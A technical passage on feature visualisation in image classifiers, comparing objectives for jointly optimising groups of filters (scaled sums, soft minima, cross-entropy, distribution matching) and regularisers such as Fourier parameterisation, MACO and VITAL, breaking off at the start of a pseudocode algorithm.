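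Learned weights can add things to the image other than the object itself. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear classifiers on the activations of a late layer of ResNet-50, one for each of 148 objects. They then trained a second classifier for each object using only photographs that the first had misclassified as containing it. The second "car" classifier, for example, was trained without any photographs of cars. The second classifiers still averaged 74% accuracy, against 81% for the first, and the two sets of weights were similar, with an average cosine of 0.62. When the researchers optimised an image for the "car" weights, vegetation and road appeared in it. Both were far less prominent after they subtracted the component that the two sets of weights shared. For the same reason, a weighted combined image for "cat" could show a sofa and still accurately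 reflect the weights.

A readable picture does not confirm that the weights were well chosen. According to *Feature Visualization*, even random directions in activation space often look interpretable, though less often than single filters do.

### Putting the filters on a common scale

Dividing each response by a typical maximum $M_k$ removes the advantage of loud filters:

$$J(x) = \sum_{k \in S} r_k(x), \qquad r_k(x) = \frac{A_k(x)}{M_k}.$$

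In the example, the maxima are 50 and 5, so the three sums become 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2, and the mixture has the highest sum. The objective is still a weighted sum, with $w_k = 1/M_k$, so it adds no computation during the optimisation.

Work on single units provides a precedent for this division. Mahendran and Vedaldi could not find one constant that suited several networks, because the networks' responses had very different ranges, so they divided each unit's response by its highest value on ImageNet's validation photographs and by the area of the unit's receptive field. They did this to keep the response in proportion to the regulariser, but dividing by the highest value works equally well for keeping filters in proportion to each other.

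The maximum must be of the same quantity that the objective uses. Suppose a filter for eyes responds at its peak of 50 at only four of the 196 positions in a 14 by 14 map, while a filter for fur responds at its peak of 10 over half the map, and both are zero elsewhere. Their averages are about 1 and 5. Dividing these averages by the peaks gives 0.02 and 0.5, so the eye filter would count for very little. Dividing by the highest average that each filter reaches on photographs avoids this.

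A maximum also depends on one extreme photograph, so a high percentile, such as the 99th, would be steadier. An optimised image can push a filter above the level it reaches on real photographs. One filter might reach three times its $M_k$ while the others stay near zero. Replacing $r_k$ with $\min(1, r_k)$ prevents that, because raising a filter's activation beyond $M_k$ no longer increases the objective.

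### Rewarding balance or rewarding strength

The minimum, $J(x) = \min_{k \in S} r_k(x)$, requires every filter to respond. It picks the mixture in the example even without scaling, but scaling still matters because, when one filter responds much more strongly than the other, the raw minimum is in practice the weaker filter's response. For example, a fourth image with responses (10, 4) would score 4 and beat (30, 3), which scores 3, although A has fallen to a fifth of its maximum.

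At each step, the minimum passes on the gradient of only one filter, the weakest. A soft minimum spreads the gradient out:

$$J_\beta(x) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\log \sum_{k \in S} e^{-\beta\, r_k(x)}.$$

Filter $k$ receives the share $e^{-\beta r_k} / \sum_{l \in S} e^{-\beta r_l}$ of the gradient. With $\beta = 5$ and two filters at 0.9 and 0.3, the weaker one receives 95% and the stronger 5%. A very small $\beta$ makes the shares nearly equal, as in the scaled sum, and a very large one gives almost all of the gradient to the weakest filter, as in the hard minimum.

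The weakness of both versions is that they require every filter in the target set to respond, including any selected by mistake. If one filter in ten cannot respond together with the others, most of the optimisation goes into trying to raise that filter's response. If its response is zero everywhere and has no gradient, the hard minimum has no gradient either and the image stops changing. Two filters that respond to different versions of the class, such as red peppers and green peppers, may never respond to the same natural image.

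DeepDream's sum of squares is at the other extreme. Restricted to a target set and averaged over the $N$ positions of the feature map, it reads

$$J(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k \in S}\sum_{i,j} a_k(i,j)^2.$$

Squaring favours responses that are already strong, so A alone beats the mixture by 2,500 to 909 if each filter responds evenly across the image, as the first table assumes. The mixture still loses after scaling, with a score of $0.6^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.72$ against 1.0 for either filter alone. With a general power $p$ in place of 2, the scaled mixture scores $2 \times 0.6^p$ and wins only if $p$ is below about 1.36. With a square root, it would win by 1.55 to 1.0, a larger lead than the plain scaled sum gives it. Squaring suits DeepDream's original purpose of showing what a layer finds in a given picture, but it is a poor choice for combining filters.

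*Feature Visualization I* offers some evidence that the exact formula matters less than this suggests. It maximises a single feature by pushing its responses towards a target of 200 at every position, and compares three ways of measuring the distance to that target. For four features of InceptionV3, all three produced the same kinds of patterns, and the plain difference produced the least noise. But if the responses stay far below 200, the gradients of the Euclidean distance and the plain difference point in nearly the same direction, so we would expect those two to agree. The third measure uses only the position furthest from the target, which is in effect a hard minimum over positions. Its success is mildly encouraging for the minimum, although it is much easier to raise the responses at all positions in one feature map together than to do the same for ten different filters.

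### Counting the other filters in the layer

None of the objectives so far includes a filter outside the target set, so an image can score well while strongly activating many other filters in the layer. *Feature Visualization I* shows this in a late layer of GoogLeNet, another Google network, where raising one feature's activation also raised a second feature that was not in the objective to almost the same level.

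Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used an objective that discourages this. They divided the weighted sum by the length of the layer's whole activation vector:

$$J(x) = \frac{w \cdot f(x)}{\lVert f(x) \rVert},$$

where $f(x)$ lists all the responses in the layer. Suppose there are two target filters with equal weights and one outsider. An image with scaled responses (0.9, 0.9, 2.0) beats one with (0.6, 0.6, 0) on the plain sum, by 1.8 to 1.2. After the division, and with $w$ scaled to length 1, the first image scores 0.54 and the second 1.00, the highest possible value. Doubling every response changes nothing, so the optimisation also gains nothing from merely making all the responses larger.

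Cross-entropy achieves something similar by treating the filters in a layer like competing classes. Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) used it in *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* to visualize single filters in an AlexNet they had trained without labels. They followed a procedure by Jason Yosinski and colleagues that contrasts the target filter with the others in its layer. Deeper layers generally showed larger textures, but some filters in the last convolutional layer seemed only to repeat textures from earlier layers.

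Caron and colleagues did not apply it to groups, but the extension is short. Convert the responses into shares with a softmax, $P_k = e^{r_k} / \sum_j e^{r_j}$, where $j$ runs over the whole layer, and maximise the average logarithm of the shares in the target set:

$$J(x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{k \in S} \log P_k(x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{k \in S} r_k(x) - \log \sum_{j} e^{r_j(x)}.$$

The derivative with respect to $r_k$ is $1/|S| - P_k$ for a target filter $k$, and the derivative with respect to $r_j$ is $-P_j$ for any other filter $j$. If two target filters hold shares of 0.7 and 0.2 and the rest of the layer holds 0.1, the objective pushes the first down with strength 0.2, the second up with 0.3, and the others down with 0.1 in total. It therefore balances the target filters while suppressing the others. The responses must be scaled, because otherwise the objective would hold A down to B's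 level.

Like a class probability, the cross-entropy objective can rise because filters outside the target set fall, without any gain in the target set. It also penalises features that normally accompany the class. If the layer has 30 fur filters and the target set contains five of them, the optimisation has to find fur that excites those five and not the other 25, and such fur may not exist on any cat. Cross-entropy is therefore narrower than the sum, because it favours what sets the target filters apart from the rest of the layer.

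### Matching or exaggerating a real image

A different approach takes the desired responses from a photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi describe two versions. In the first, called inversion, the optimisation starts from noise and reduces the distance between the image's responses and those of a photograph $x_0$. A mask restricts the comparison to chosen components:

$$\ell(x) = \frac{\lVert (\Phi(x) - \Phi(x_0)) \odot m \rVert^2}{\lVert \Phi(x_0) \odot m \rVert^2},$$

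where $\Phi(x)$ holds the layer's responses and $m$ is 1 for the components to match and 0 for the rest. In the second version, caricaturisation, the photograph itself is the starting point, and its positive responses serve as weights in a weighted sum. Whatever the layer detected in the photograph becomes more pronounced.

The two versions can favor different images. Suppose the photograph produces responses of 20 in filter A and 4 in filter B. The caricature objective, $20A + 4B$, gives the three images of the example 1,000, 20 and 612 points, so the image that activates only A wins again, this time because A has both larger responses and a larger weight. The squared distances from (20, 4) are 916, 401 and 101, so matching selects the mixture. Matching stops rewarding a filter once its response reaches the target. The responses still need scaling, because an image with (20, 0) would be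 closer to the target than the mixture even though B does not respond to it at all.

Mahendran and Vedaldi applied inversion to groups of filters in a close relative of AlexNet, whose early layers consist of two blocks of filters that work independently. They reconstructed an abstract picture from each block separately and found that one block was tuned to colour and the other to brightness and sharp edges, a difference that no single-filter image could have shown.

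A single photograph, however, contains too much individual detail to be the target for a class concept. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that the first few layers allow a nearly exact reconstruction and that every layer before the fully connected ones preserves details of the individual photograph. Inverting each layer's response to a cat photograph would therefore mostly show that cat, with more blur at later layers. The target could instead be each filter's average response over many cat photographs, ignoring where in the image the response occurs. But these averages may form a combination that no single image produces, such as half a face and half a side view.

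### Why the first layer can fail

Some failures are unrelated to the balance between filters. In the first layer, for example, a filter's average response can be the same whether or not the image contains the pattern that the filter detects.

Consider the responses before the network sets negative values to zero, a step known as the ReLU. Assume also that the image wraps around, so that its right edge adjoins its left and its bottom its top. As the filter slides across the image, every pixel meets every weight exactly once. The average over all $N$ positions is then

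$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\Big(b_k + \sum_c \sum_{u,v} w_k(c,u,v)\,x_c(i+u,\,j+v)\Big) = b_k + \sum_c \bar{x}_c \sum_{u,v} w_k(c,u,v),$$

where $\bar{x}_c$ is the mean of colour channel $c$. Only the mean colour of the image is left. The gradient is the same for every pixel of a channel, so gradient ascent can make the whole image redder or bluer but cannot draw a line.

An edge filter has positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other, and in the ideal case they sum to zero in each colour. If images wrapped around at their borders, the filter's average response would then be the same for every image, and its gradient would be zero at every pixel. VGG-16 pads its images with zeros instead, so a gradient would remain, but only in the outermost ring of pixels. If a target set has nine such edge filters and one colour filter, using the sum of their averages as the objective produces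 a flat patch of colour, to which the edge filters contribute nothing.

*Feature Visualization I* made first-layer images from InceptionV3 that are mostly plain colours. Some are grey, which the tutorial attributes to a lack of gradient. The derivation would explain both the plain colours and the grey. But a filter also has no gradient if its response is zero everywhere after the ReLU, and we can't tell from the grey images alone which explanation is right.

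Measuring the response after the ReLU solves this problem but creates another. In a single row of pixels with values between 0 and 1, again wrapped around, the filter [1, −1] responds where brightness drops from one pixel to the next, and the filter [−1, 1] responds where it rises. Neither filter has a constant term. Brightness returns to its starting value after one trip around the row, so the drops and the rises add up to the same total. The two filters therefore have the same average response on every image.

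They also share an optimum, an alternating pattern. For the row (1, 0, 1, 0), the first filter's responses are 1, 0, 1, 0 and the second's are 0, 1, 0, 1, so both average 0.5. The smoother row (1, 1, 0, 0) gives both an average of only 0.25. Images made for either filter alone or for the pair all show the same one-pixel-wide stripes. No joint objective built from the two averages, such as their sum or minimum, can separate the filters, because the averages are always equal. Giving both filters the same constant, anywhere between −1 and 1, makes their averages differ on some images, but the alternating pattern remains the best for both.

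Maximising the response at a single position would distinguish the two filters, because the first responds most strongly to a bright pixel on the left and a dark one on the right, and the second to the reverse. However, the resulting image would be only as large as the receptive field, which is three pixels wide in VGG-16's first layer. Fine stripes at the start of a sequence can come from several different target sets, so they are not evidence of what distinguishes the chosen filters.

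### Collage, blend or winner

Joint optimisation can end in three ways. The image can become a collage, where each filter has its own patch, or a blend, where one pattern activates several filters at the same places. In the third case, one filter responds strongly and the others hardly respond.

Which image scores best depends partly on the objective. The table below uses filters A and B again, with each filter's responses divided by its maximum. In the "blend at 60%", both filters respond at 60% of their maxima everywhere. In the collage, each filter responds fully in its own half and not at all in the other.

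| Image | Sum | Minimum of the averages | Sum of squares | Minimum at each position, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Collage of two halves | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Blend at 60% | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.6 |
| Blend at 40% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.4 |

If the two patterns are compatible enough for a blend to reach 60%, the sum and both minimums select it. If a blend can reach only 40%, the sum scores a collage and a single winner equally, so chance or the starting noise determines which one appears. The minimum of the averages rules out a single winner but allows a collage. Only taking the minimum at each position before averaging still selects a blend. This objective is often too strict, because filters that detect different parts of an object, such as a cat's ears and paws, should respond in different places, and a collage is the sensible result for them.

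The choice of filters matters as much as the formula. *Feature Visualization* could blend black and white with a mosaic because a picture's colour and pattern can vary independently. The article also moved gradually from one filter to another by shifting the weights. To make those images coherent, it added a small term to the objective that kept lower-layer activations similar from image to image, and it had the images share part of their underlying description so that objects stayed aligned. Without such measures, two combined images with slightly different weights may have quite different layouts, and much of the difference would be accidental.

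How much the patches in a collage interfere with each other also depends on the layer's depth. A boundary between two patches disturbs a filter's responses only where its receptive field crosses that boundary. In VGG-16's first layers, this affects a strip only a few pixels wide, so a collage causes almost no interference. In the last convolutional layer, the receptive field is nearly as wide as the image, so patches should interfere much more, though perhaps less than that width implies. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that the region that influences a response can be significantly smaller than the nominal receptive field.

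The picture alone may not reveal which outcome occurred, but the feature maps will. Running the finished image through the network once more gives every $r_k$, and a winner shows up as one high value among low ones. To separate collages from blends, one can measure how far two maps overlap:

$$o_{kl} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} a_k(i,j)\,a_l(i,j)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} a_k(i,j)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} a_l(i,j)^2}}.$$

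This is 1 if the two filters respond in the same places and in the same proportions, and 0 if they never respond together. Any published combined image should include these numbers, because a reader can't tell from an image of fur whether one filter responded to it or ten.

### Groups found by factorisation

Instead of ranking filters one at a time and then deciding how to weight them, one can look for filters that already work together. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, did this with non-negative matrix factorisation. They ran a photograph through GoogLeNet and arranged one layer's responses in a table with a row for each position and a column for each filter. The method approximates this table with a small number $G$ of groups:

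$$a_k(i,j) \approx \sum_{g=1}^{G} p_g(i,j)\,f_{gk}, \qquad p_g(i,j) \ge 0,\quad f_{gk} \ge 0.$$

Here $f_{gk}$ is the weight of filter $k$ in group $g$, and $p_g(i,j)$ is the strength of the group at each position. If two ear filters always respond together, one twice as strongly as the other, they can form a group with weights 2 and 1. Each group's weights yield a combined image, and its strengths show where in the photograph the group was active. Neither the weights nor the strengths may be negative. This constraint makes the approximation less efficient, but in the experience of Olah and colleagues it also made the groups more independent and more meaningful.

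The factorisation can be applied to the activations, which groups filters by what the network detected, or to gradient times activation, which groups them by what contributed to the result. The second is closer to the purpose of a class sequence, but these products can be negative, so they need a modified method.

Groups found separately at each layer may be unrelated. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes a way to make them compatible, which is a step towards a sequence across layers. The method first calculates how much each response in the earlier layer contributes to each group in the later one. It then splits the response in proportion to the absolute contributions and factorises the enlarged table. A filter that contributes to the later "ear" group in one place and the "grass" group in another can therefore belong to two earlier groups. Olah and colleagues were not confident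 that this was the best formulation and expected later work to replace it.

The groups apply to one photograph only. Olah and colleagues write that reusing them on another image would not be effective, and that any grouping loses information. One could extend the method to a class by stacking the tables from several hundred photographs and factorising them together, but Olah and colleagues do not test this. In language models, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) found that certain combinations of neurons recur across features with related meanings (*Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*). If convolutional filters behave similarly, groups found for "tabby" should partly reappear for "Egyptian cat".

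### Summing the features behind a prediction

TEXTER, a system by Yamauchi and colleagues, sums the six features that contribute most to a prediction, as ranked by integrated gradients. This method averages the gradient of the class logit over 100 steps between an all-zero activation vector and the real one, then multiplies the average by the activation. TEXTER optimises the image for 512 steps using magnitude-constrained optimisation, a regulariser that fixes part of the image's frequency content.

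The formulas allow any layer, but the experiments use only the last one before the classification step. The objective counts the six chosen features equally, regardless of the activation and classifier weight behind each one's score. A feature that contributed ten times as much to the prediction as another therefore has no more influence on the image unless it also activates more strongly. Yamauchi and colleagues did not compare the plain sum with a weighted or scaled one.

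Besides checking whether the classifier recognised the images, they compared all its logits for each image with those for the original photograph. The average cosine similarity was 0.72 for ResNet-18 and 0.74 for ResNet-50. So the images reproduced a good part of the classifier's response to the photograph, including its scores for other classes, although they were optimised for only six features.

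The choice of features mattered a great deal. Yamauchi and colleagues repeated the test with features from a sparse autoencoder that had eight times as many features as the original layer. On the vision transformer, the share of images assigned to the original class rose from 11% to 99%. It fell from 92% to 80% and 83% on the ResNets, and from 79% to 48% on a ResNet-50 trained without labels. The objective was a plain sum of six responses in every case, so when joint optimisation fails, the cause may be the units rather than the formula.

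The result depends on which features are targeted. In one example, the classifier mistook a photograph of a water snake for a stick insect. For this photograph, TEXTER's picture led to phrases such as "slender antennae" with the features chosen for "stick insect", and to "slithering through vegetation" with those chosen for "water snake".

TEXTER produces these phrases by comparing its picture with a list of candidate descriptions, and most of the remaining evaluation tests the phrases. In one test, a segmentation model marked the region of the photograph that each phrase referred to. Yamauchi and colleagues then added these regions step by step to a blank image and recorded the class score. For ResNet-18, the average score was 0.508 with TEXTER's phrases and 0.469 with phrases picked at random from the list. When they deleted the regions from the photograph instead, where a lower score is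 better, the scores were 0.246 with TEXTER's phrases and 0.278 with random ones. Both differences favor TEXTER but are small, and they depend on the segmentation model and the list of phrases as well as on the picture. Yamauchi and colleagues acknowledge that the test works badly when evidence is spread out or when two phrases refer to overlapping regions.

They also mention that their images tend to contain repeated patterns, as expected from an objective that averages over positions. To keep the repetition from distorting the descriptions, they cut six random patches, each 25% to 30% of the image's width, from each image and averaged the results.

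## Optimising the image, and what regularisers add to it

Plain gradient ascent produces noise, which regularisers suppress by adding assumptions about what images look like. Some assume only that a pattern should survive a small shift, while others contain whole objects or photographs of the class itself. When a regulariser adds more content, a recognisable cat in the optimised image is weaker evidence about the filters.

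### Why plain ascent produces noise

A filter deep in the network depends on many pixel values, so tiny changes to them can add up to a large change in its response. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers. Suppose the response changes by an average of 0.001 per unit change in each number, rising for some and falling for others. If every number, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves by 0.01 in the direction that raises the response, the response rises by about 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 1.5, but the change to the image is too small to see. Brightening a whole patch raises the response much less, because the gradients of neighbouring pixels often have opposite signs and cancel. Adversarial examples, which are photographs with tiny alterations that make a classifier give a wrong answer, rely on the same sensitivity.

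The structure of the network also leaves a pattern in the noise. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, explain that backpropagation spreads each gradient value over the patch of input that the filter covered. If a filter is three positions wide and moves two positions at a time, some inputs receive twice as many contributions as their neighbours. In two dimensions the factor is four, and the image shows a checkerboard. VGG-16 avoids this because its filters move one position at a time, but its pooling steps pass the entire gradient to one position in each two-by-two block. Odena and colleagues believe that this kind of pooling causes less regular noise. They also suggest that the artefacts partly cancel when DeepDream optimises many features at once, so a combined image may be slightly cleaner than a single-filter image.

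Even without noise, gradient ascent can miss the best image. Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024), in *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization*, built toy problems whose best image is plain white. In the simplest, pixel values range from −1 to 1, and the score is the sum of the positive values. A pixel that starts below zero has zero gradient, so it never changes. In another problem, each pixel contributes $L(x) + L(-0.2x)$, where $L$ keeps positive numbers and multiplies negative ones by 0.1. A white pixel scores 0.98 and a black one only 0.1, but a pixel that starts below zero moves towards black because the slope there is −0.1. In both problems, the final image therefore depends on the starting noise.

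Their remedy is to calculate the gradient as if each ReLU let a fraction of the negative values through. For the class logits of a ResNet-18, this raised the average response after 500 steps from about 300 to about 330. But when they set the fraction far too high, at 0.3, something like animal faces appeared in the image for "poncho". The altered gradient had added content unrelated to the target, even though the optimisation used no model of natural images. They suspect this happened because a large part of the network specialises in faces.

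### Random transformations and smoothness penalties

The remedy that assumes least is to shift, rotate or rescale the image by a small random amount before each step. Gradient ascent then works on an average over transformations,

$$\max_x\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[J(\tau(x))\big],$$

where $\tau$ is a randomly chosen transformation and $J$ the joint objective. Noise that depends on exact pixel positions loses its effect when the image moves by one pixel, whereas an ear is still an ear. Odena and colleagues show the difference with DeepDream: severe artefacts when the network sees the image in a fixed position, and milder ones when the position changes at each step.

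Regularisation weakens the response. When Linse and colleagues applied a slight blur and small rotations after each step, the average logit after 500 steps was about 100 instead of 300. Part of that gap may be due to slower optimisation, but it suggests that much of the unregularised response came from detail that a small disturbance would destroy.

A smoothness penalty attacks fine detail directly. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels,

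$$\mathrm{TV}(x) = \sum_{i,j} |x(i+1,j) - x(i,j)| + |x(i,j+1) - x(i,j)|,$$

and the optimisation maximises $J(x) - \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(x)$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The row of pixels (0, 1, 0, 1) has a total variation of 3, while (0, 0, 1, 1) has a total variation of 1. Flovik combined this penalty with another on large pixel values and with random transformations. Blurring the image at each step has a similar effect.

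Neither method contains any information about cats, but both can remove features that the filters detect. *Feature Visualization* warns that they suppress genuine edges along with the noise. In a class sequence, this would do the most damage in the first few layers, where the filters respond to edges and fine stripes.

Starting with a small image and enlarging it during the optimisation is another way to favour broad shapes. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) tried this on a model of brain responses, not a classifier, with a face-selective area of the brain as the target. Going from 64 to 128 to 256 pixels, instead of starting at full size, raised the ratio of the target's response to the average response of other areas from 3.59 to 13.33. Using three independent colour channels gave a similar score to greyscale but brought back noise, covering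 the face with fine pink and teal texture.

### Optimising waves instead of pixels

Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that span the whole picture to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. In photographs the broad waves are much the stronger. *Feature Visualization* builds this into the optimisation by writing the image as

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z),$$

where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform, which adds the waves up. The coefficients $z$ are what the optimisation changes, and $w$ holds fixed weights, larger for broad waves than for fine ones. One gradient step on $z$ changes the image, up to a constant factor, by

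$$\Delta x = \eta\,\mathcal{F}^{-1}\Big(w^2 \odot \mathcal{F}\Big(\frac{\partial J}{\partial x}\Big)\Big).$$

If the weights are inversely proportional to frequency, the amplitude of a wave with 2 cycles across the image changes $(100/2)^2 = 2{,}500$ times as much as that of a wave with 100 cycles and the same gradient. With Adam, a common optimiser that gives all coefficients steps of roughly equal size, the ratio is about 50.

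If the weights all equal 1, the formula gives the ordinary pixel update in different coordinates, so any difference between the two updates comes from the weights. Zhu and Cangelosi credit the Fourier form itself with suppressing noise, but their pseudocode has no weights and uses a plain gradient step. The suppression would then have to come from the random transformations in the pseudocode or from details of the implementation.

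*Feature Visualization* treats colour in a similar way, using the correlations between colour channels in the training photographs. Fine detail can still build up if the gradient favours it for long enough. The method changes the route the optimisation takes but not the height of any peak, so the article leaves open whether the method counts as a regulariser. It does add information about how strong each kind of wave usually is in photographs and which colours go together, but this information is the same for every class.

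### MACO: fixing the strength of every wave

Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is its position. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, fix all the magnitudes and optimise only the phases $\varphi$:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}), \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \mathcal{D}}\,|\mathcal{F}(x')|.$$

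Here $r$ is the average magnitude of each wave over a large set of photographs $\mathcal{D}$, such as ImageNet. Magnitude-constrained optimisation (MACO) changes only the phase of each wave, which shifts the wave without making it stronger, so high-frequency noise cannot build up. It optimises phase because psychophysical experiments have found that people recognise objects mainly by phase.

The problem that prompted MACO was excess high-frequency energy. Fel and colleagues found far more of it in images made for a vision transformer with the older Fourier method than in photographs. They did not see this in VGG, so the weighted Fourier form with random transformations may be enough for the running example, VGG-16.

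The constraint also rules out some optima at the start of a sequence, because every MACO image has the same mixture of coarse and fine detail. A picture of only fine stripes would need nearly all its strength in a few waves, so MACO cannot produce one, even for filters that respond best to such stripes. Its images always include broad patches of light and dark, whatever the target set.

To compare methods, Fel and colleagues used each one to make 500 images for class logits on each of three networks, then tested the images on six other classifiers. For images made on a ResNet, the six classifiers recognised the intended class in 82% to 97% of the MACO images and 20% to 64% of those made with the older Fourier method. They also measured the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features of generated images with those of photographs. Lower values mean a closer match. On the ResNet,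 the two methods had similar FIDs, 312.7 for MACO and 318.2 for the Fourier method.

It is also unclear how much of MACO's advantage comes from the fixed magnitudes. MACO enlarges a random crop of about a quarter of the image at each step and adds noise. Fel and colleagues removed both on FlexiViT, a vision transformer:

| Images for FlexiViT's class logits | FID | Logit reached |
|---|---|---|
| MACO with crops and noise | 208.1 | 5.05 |
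| MACO without them | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Fourier method with its transformations | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| Fourier method without them | 312.5 | 12.4 |

Without the random changes, MACO has a slightly worse FID than the Fourier method, but it is still slightly better on the other measure, the distance from photographs of the class inside the network. The crops thus seem to matter at least as much as the constraint. The last column also shows a trade-off, since the images closest to photographs excite the logit less than half as much as the noisy ones.

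In one experiment, 174 participants saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and chose the one they thought would excite a class logit more. Compared with seeing no example images, seeing MACO images multiplied the odds of a correct choice by 2.0 or 2.5, depending on whether a mask faded out the less important areas. The older Fourier images made no significant difference. The experiment tested only class logits, and later studies of hidden filters have produced more mixed evidence about what people learn.

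### Image generators as priors

A generator adds far more than a spectrum, because it has learned from photographs what whole objects look like. The optimisation changes the generator's input $h$ rather than the pixels, and maximises $J(G(h))$, where $G$ turns $h$ into a picture. In 2016 Anh Nguyen and colleagues did this with a generative adversarial network, whose generator is trained to produce pictures that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones.

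*DEXTER* (2025) applies the idea to groups of neurons, using the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion as the generator. It leaves the generator and the classifier unchanged and optimises a text prompt until the resulting picture activates the chosen neurons. The joint objective is much like that of a combined image, but every picture has to be generated from a text description.

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which proposes a competing method, argues that this step loses information, and that the loss can make the method ineffective for units inside the network. For example, no short phrase describes the exact stripe pattern that an early filter detects, and a generator trained on photographs tends to put stripes on something. If it draws a zebra, the generator has added the legs and head, though the stripes may come from the filters.

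*Feature Visualization* notes that learned priors give the most photorealistic results but make it unclear what came from the classifier. Using a generator as the prior would probably distort a class sequence most in the early layers, because recognisable objects could appear there long before the classifier has any filters for them.

### VITAL: matching real photographs

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) optimises an image so that its feature maps in several layers have the same distribution of values as those of real images, instead of maximising activations. For a class, the reference images are 50 random training photographs of that class. For a hidden filter, they are the 50 small patches of photographs that activate it most.

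The comparison sorts the values in each feature map and ignores their positions. Suppose a map has four positions and the reference values, sorted, are 0, 0, 1 and 9, perhaps because each photograph contains one eye. If the current image gives 5, 2, 8 and 7, the method pairs the smallest value with the smallest, and so on up to the largest. The targets for the four positions are then 0, 0, 9 and 1, and the loss is the average squared difference:

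$$\frac{(5-0)^2 + (2-0)^2 + (8-9)^2 + (7-1)^2}{4} = 16.5.$$

Reducing the loss leaves one strong response and three weak ones. VITAL penalises a picture full of eyes unless the reference images are full of eyes too, whereas an average over the map would reward it. With several reference images, VITAL averages their sorted values.

Photographs of a bird's beak often contain grass, and matching the distributions would reproduce the grass too. For hidden filters, VITAL therefore multiplies each response by its relevance to the target. It computes relevance by layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the target's response and divides it, layer by layer, among the earlier responses that produced it.

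The same technique works for groups of filters. Görgün and colleagues used CRAFT, a factorisation method, to find directions in the activation space of a ResNet-50, then started the relevance calculation from the weights of each direction. They labelled the images for the five main "tabby cat" directions cat face, striped fur, whisker, brown fur and white fur. These are combined images in the sense used here, though only for the last convolutional layer.

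The main evaluation used three images per ImageNet class from each method. It measured how often an image was assigned to its intended class by the ResNet-50 and by CLIP, a separate model that matches pictures to descriptions.

| Method | ResNet-50 assigns intended class | CLIP assigns intended class |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier method | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
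| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | not reported | 69.1% |

DeepInversion optimises the class logit and also uses statistics of the network's features, but it cannot visualise hidden filters.

MACO's 29.4% is hard to reconcile with the 82% to 97% that Fel and colleagues measured on other classifiers, or with the 92% that Yamauchi and colleagues obtained with MACO on the same kind of network. The studies used different versions of the ResNet, different objectives and different image sizes. The share fell to 2.1% when Görgün and colleagues changed only the width of the MACO images, from 224 to 1,024 pixels. Differences between methods in such tables may therefore partly reflect the settings.

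VITAL's near-perfect recognition is weaker evidence than it looks. For a class, its standard loss does not contain the class logit. It contains the feature maps of 50 photographs of the class, so a cat appears because the reference images show cats. Görgün and colleagues made this visible by adding images of other classes to the reference set:

| Images from other classes | ResNet-50 assigns intended class | CLIP assigns intended class |
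|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 61.0% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 56.2% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 47.3% |

The pictures became harder to recognise although neither the network nor the class had changed. Choosing reference images without regard to class or activation produced incoherent results.

Hidden filters are more relevant here. For 90 of them, Görgün and colleagues compared the response to synthetic images with the response to the 50 photographs that excite each filter most. On a scale where 0.5 means that neither group excites the filter more, VITAL scored 0.56, the Fourier method 0.31 and MACO 0.26. The Fourier and MACO images therefore excited the filters less than the best photographs did, which is odd because both methods are designed only to maximise the response. This may be because both runs optimised enlarged crops, while the test presumably used whole images, in which every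 pattern is smaller.

In one study, 58 participants also rated VITAL's images higher than those of the other methods, and their free descriptions of VITAL's images were closer to the class names. In another, 42 participants predicted which version of a photograph would excite a unit more. For hidden filters, they were right 95.2% of the time with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with the Fourier method. These percentages are consistent with 126 answers per method, in which case VITAL's lead over MACO would amount to eight answers. Görgün and colleagues report no result for people who saw no example images, but in a pilot by Fel and colleagues, which used one version of this task, such people were right 83% of the time.

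Another drawback of VITAL for a sequence across layers is that it matches only layers below the target, so the number of layers it matches grows with the depth of the target set. In a ResNet-50, matching the early blocks alone produced colours and textures, and adding later blocks brought in shape. A VITAL sequence would therefore tend to go from texture to object whichever filters one chose. The reference patches also determine which meaning of a polysemantic filter appears. Görgün and colleagues show a filter that responds to both burritos and dogs' bodies, and separate the two by clustering its patches. If the references came only from dog photographs, the image would never show the burrito.

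### An algorithm for one combined image

The weighted Fourier form with random transformations is a reasonable default for a sequence meant to show what the filters respond to, because it adds little content to the image and suits VGG-16. The following pseudocode uses the settings from *Feature Visualization* and the scaled sum as the joint objective.

```
given: network, layer L, target set S, random seed
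       M[k]  highest average response of filter k on photographs
       w     weights, large for broad waves and small for fine ones

z = small random Fourier coefficients, drawn with the seed

repeat 2,560 times:
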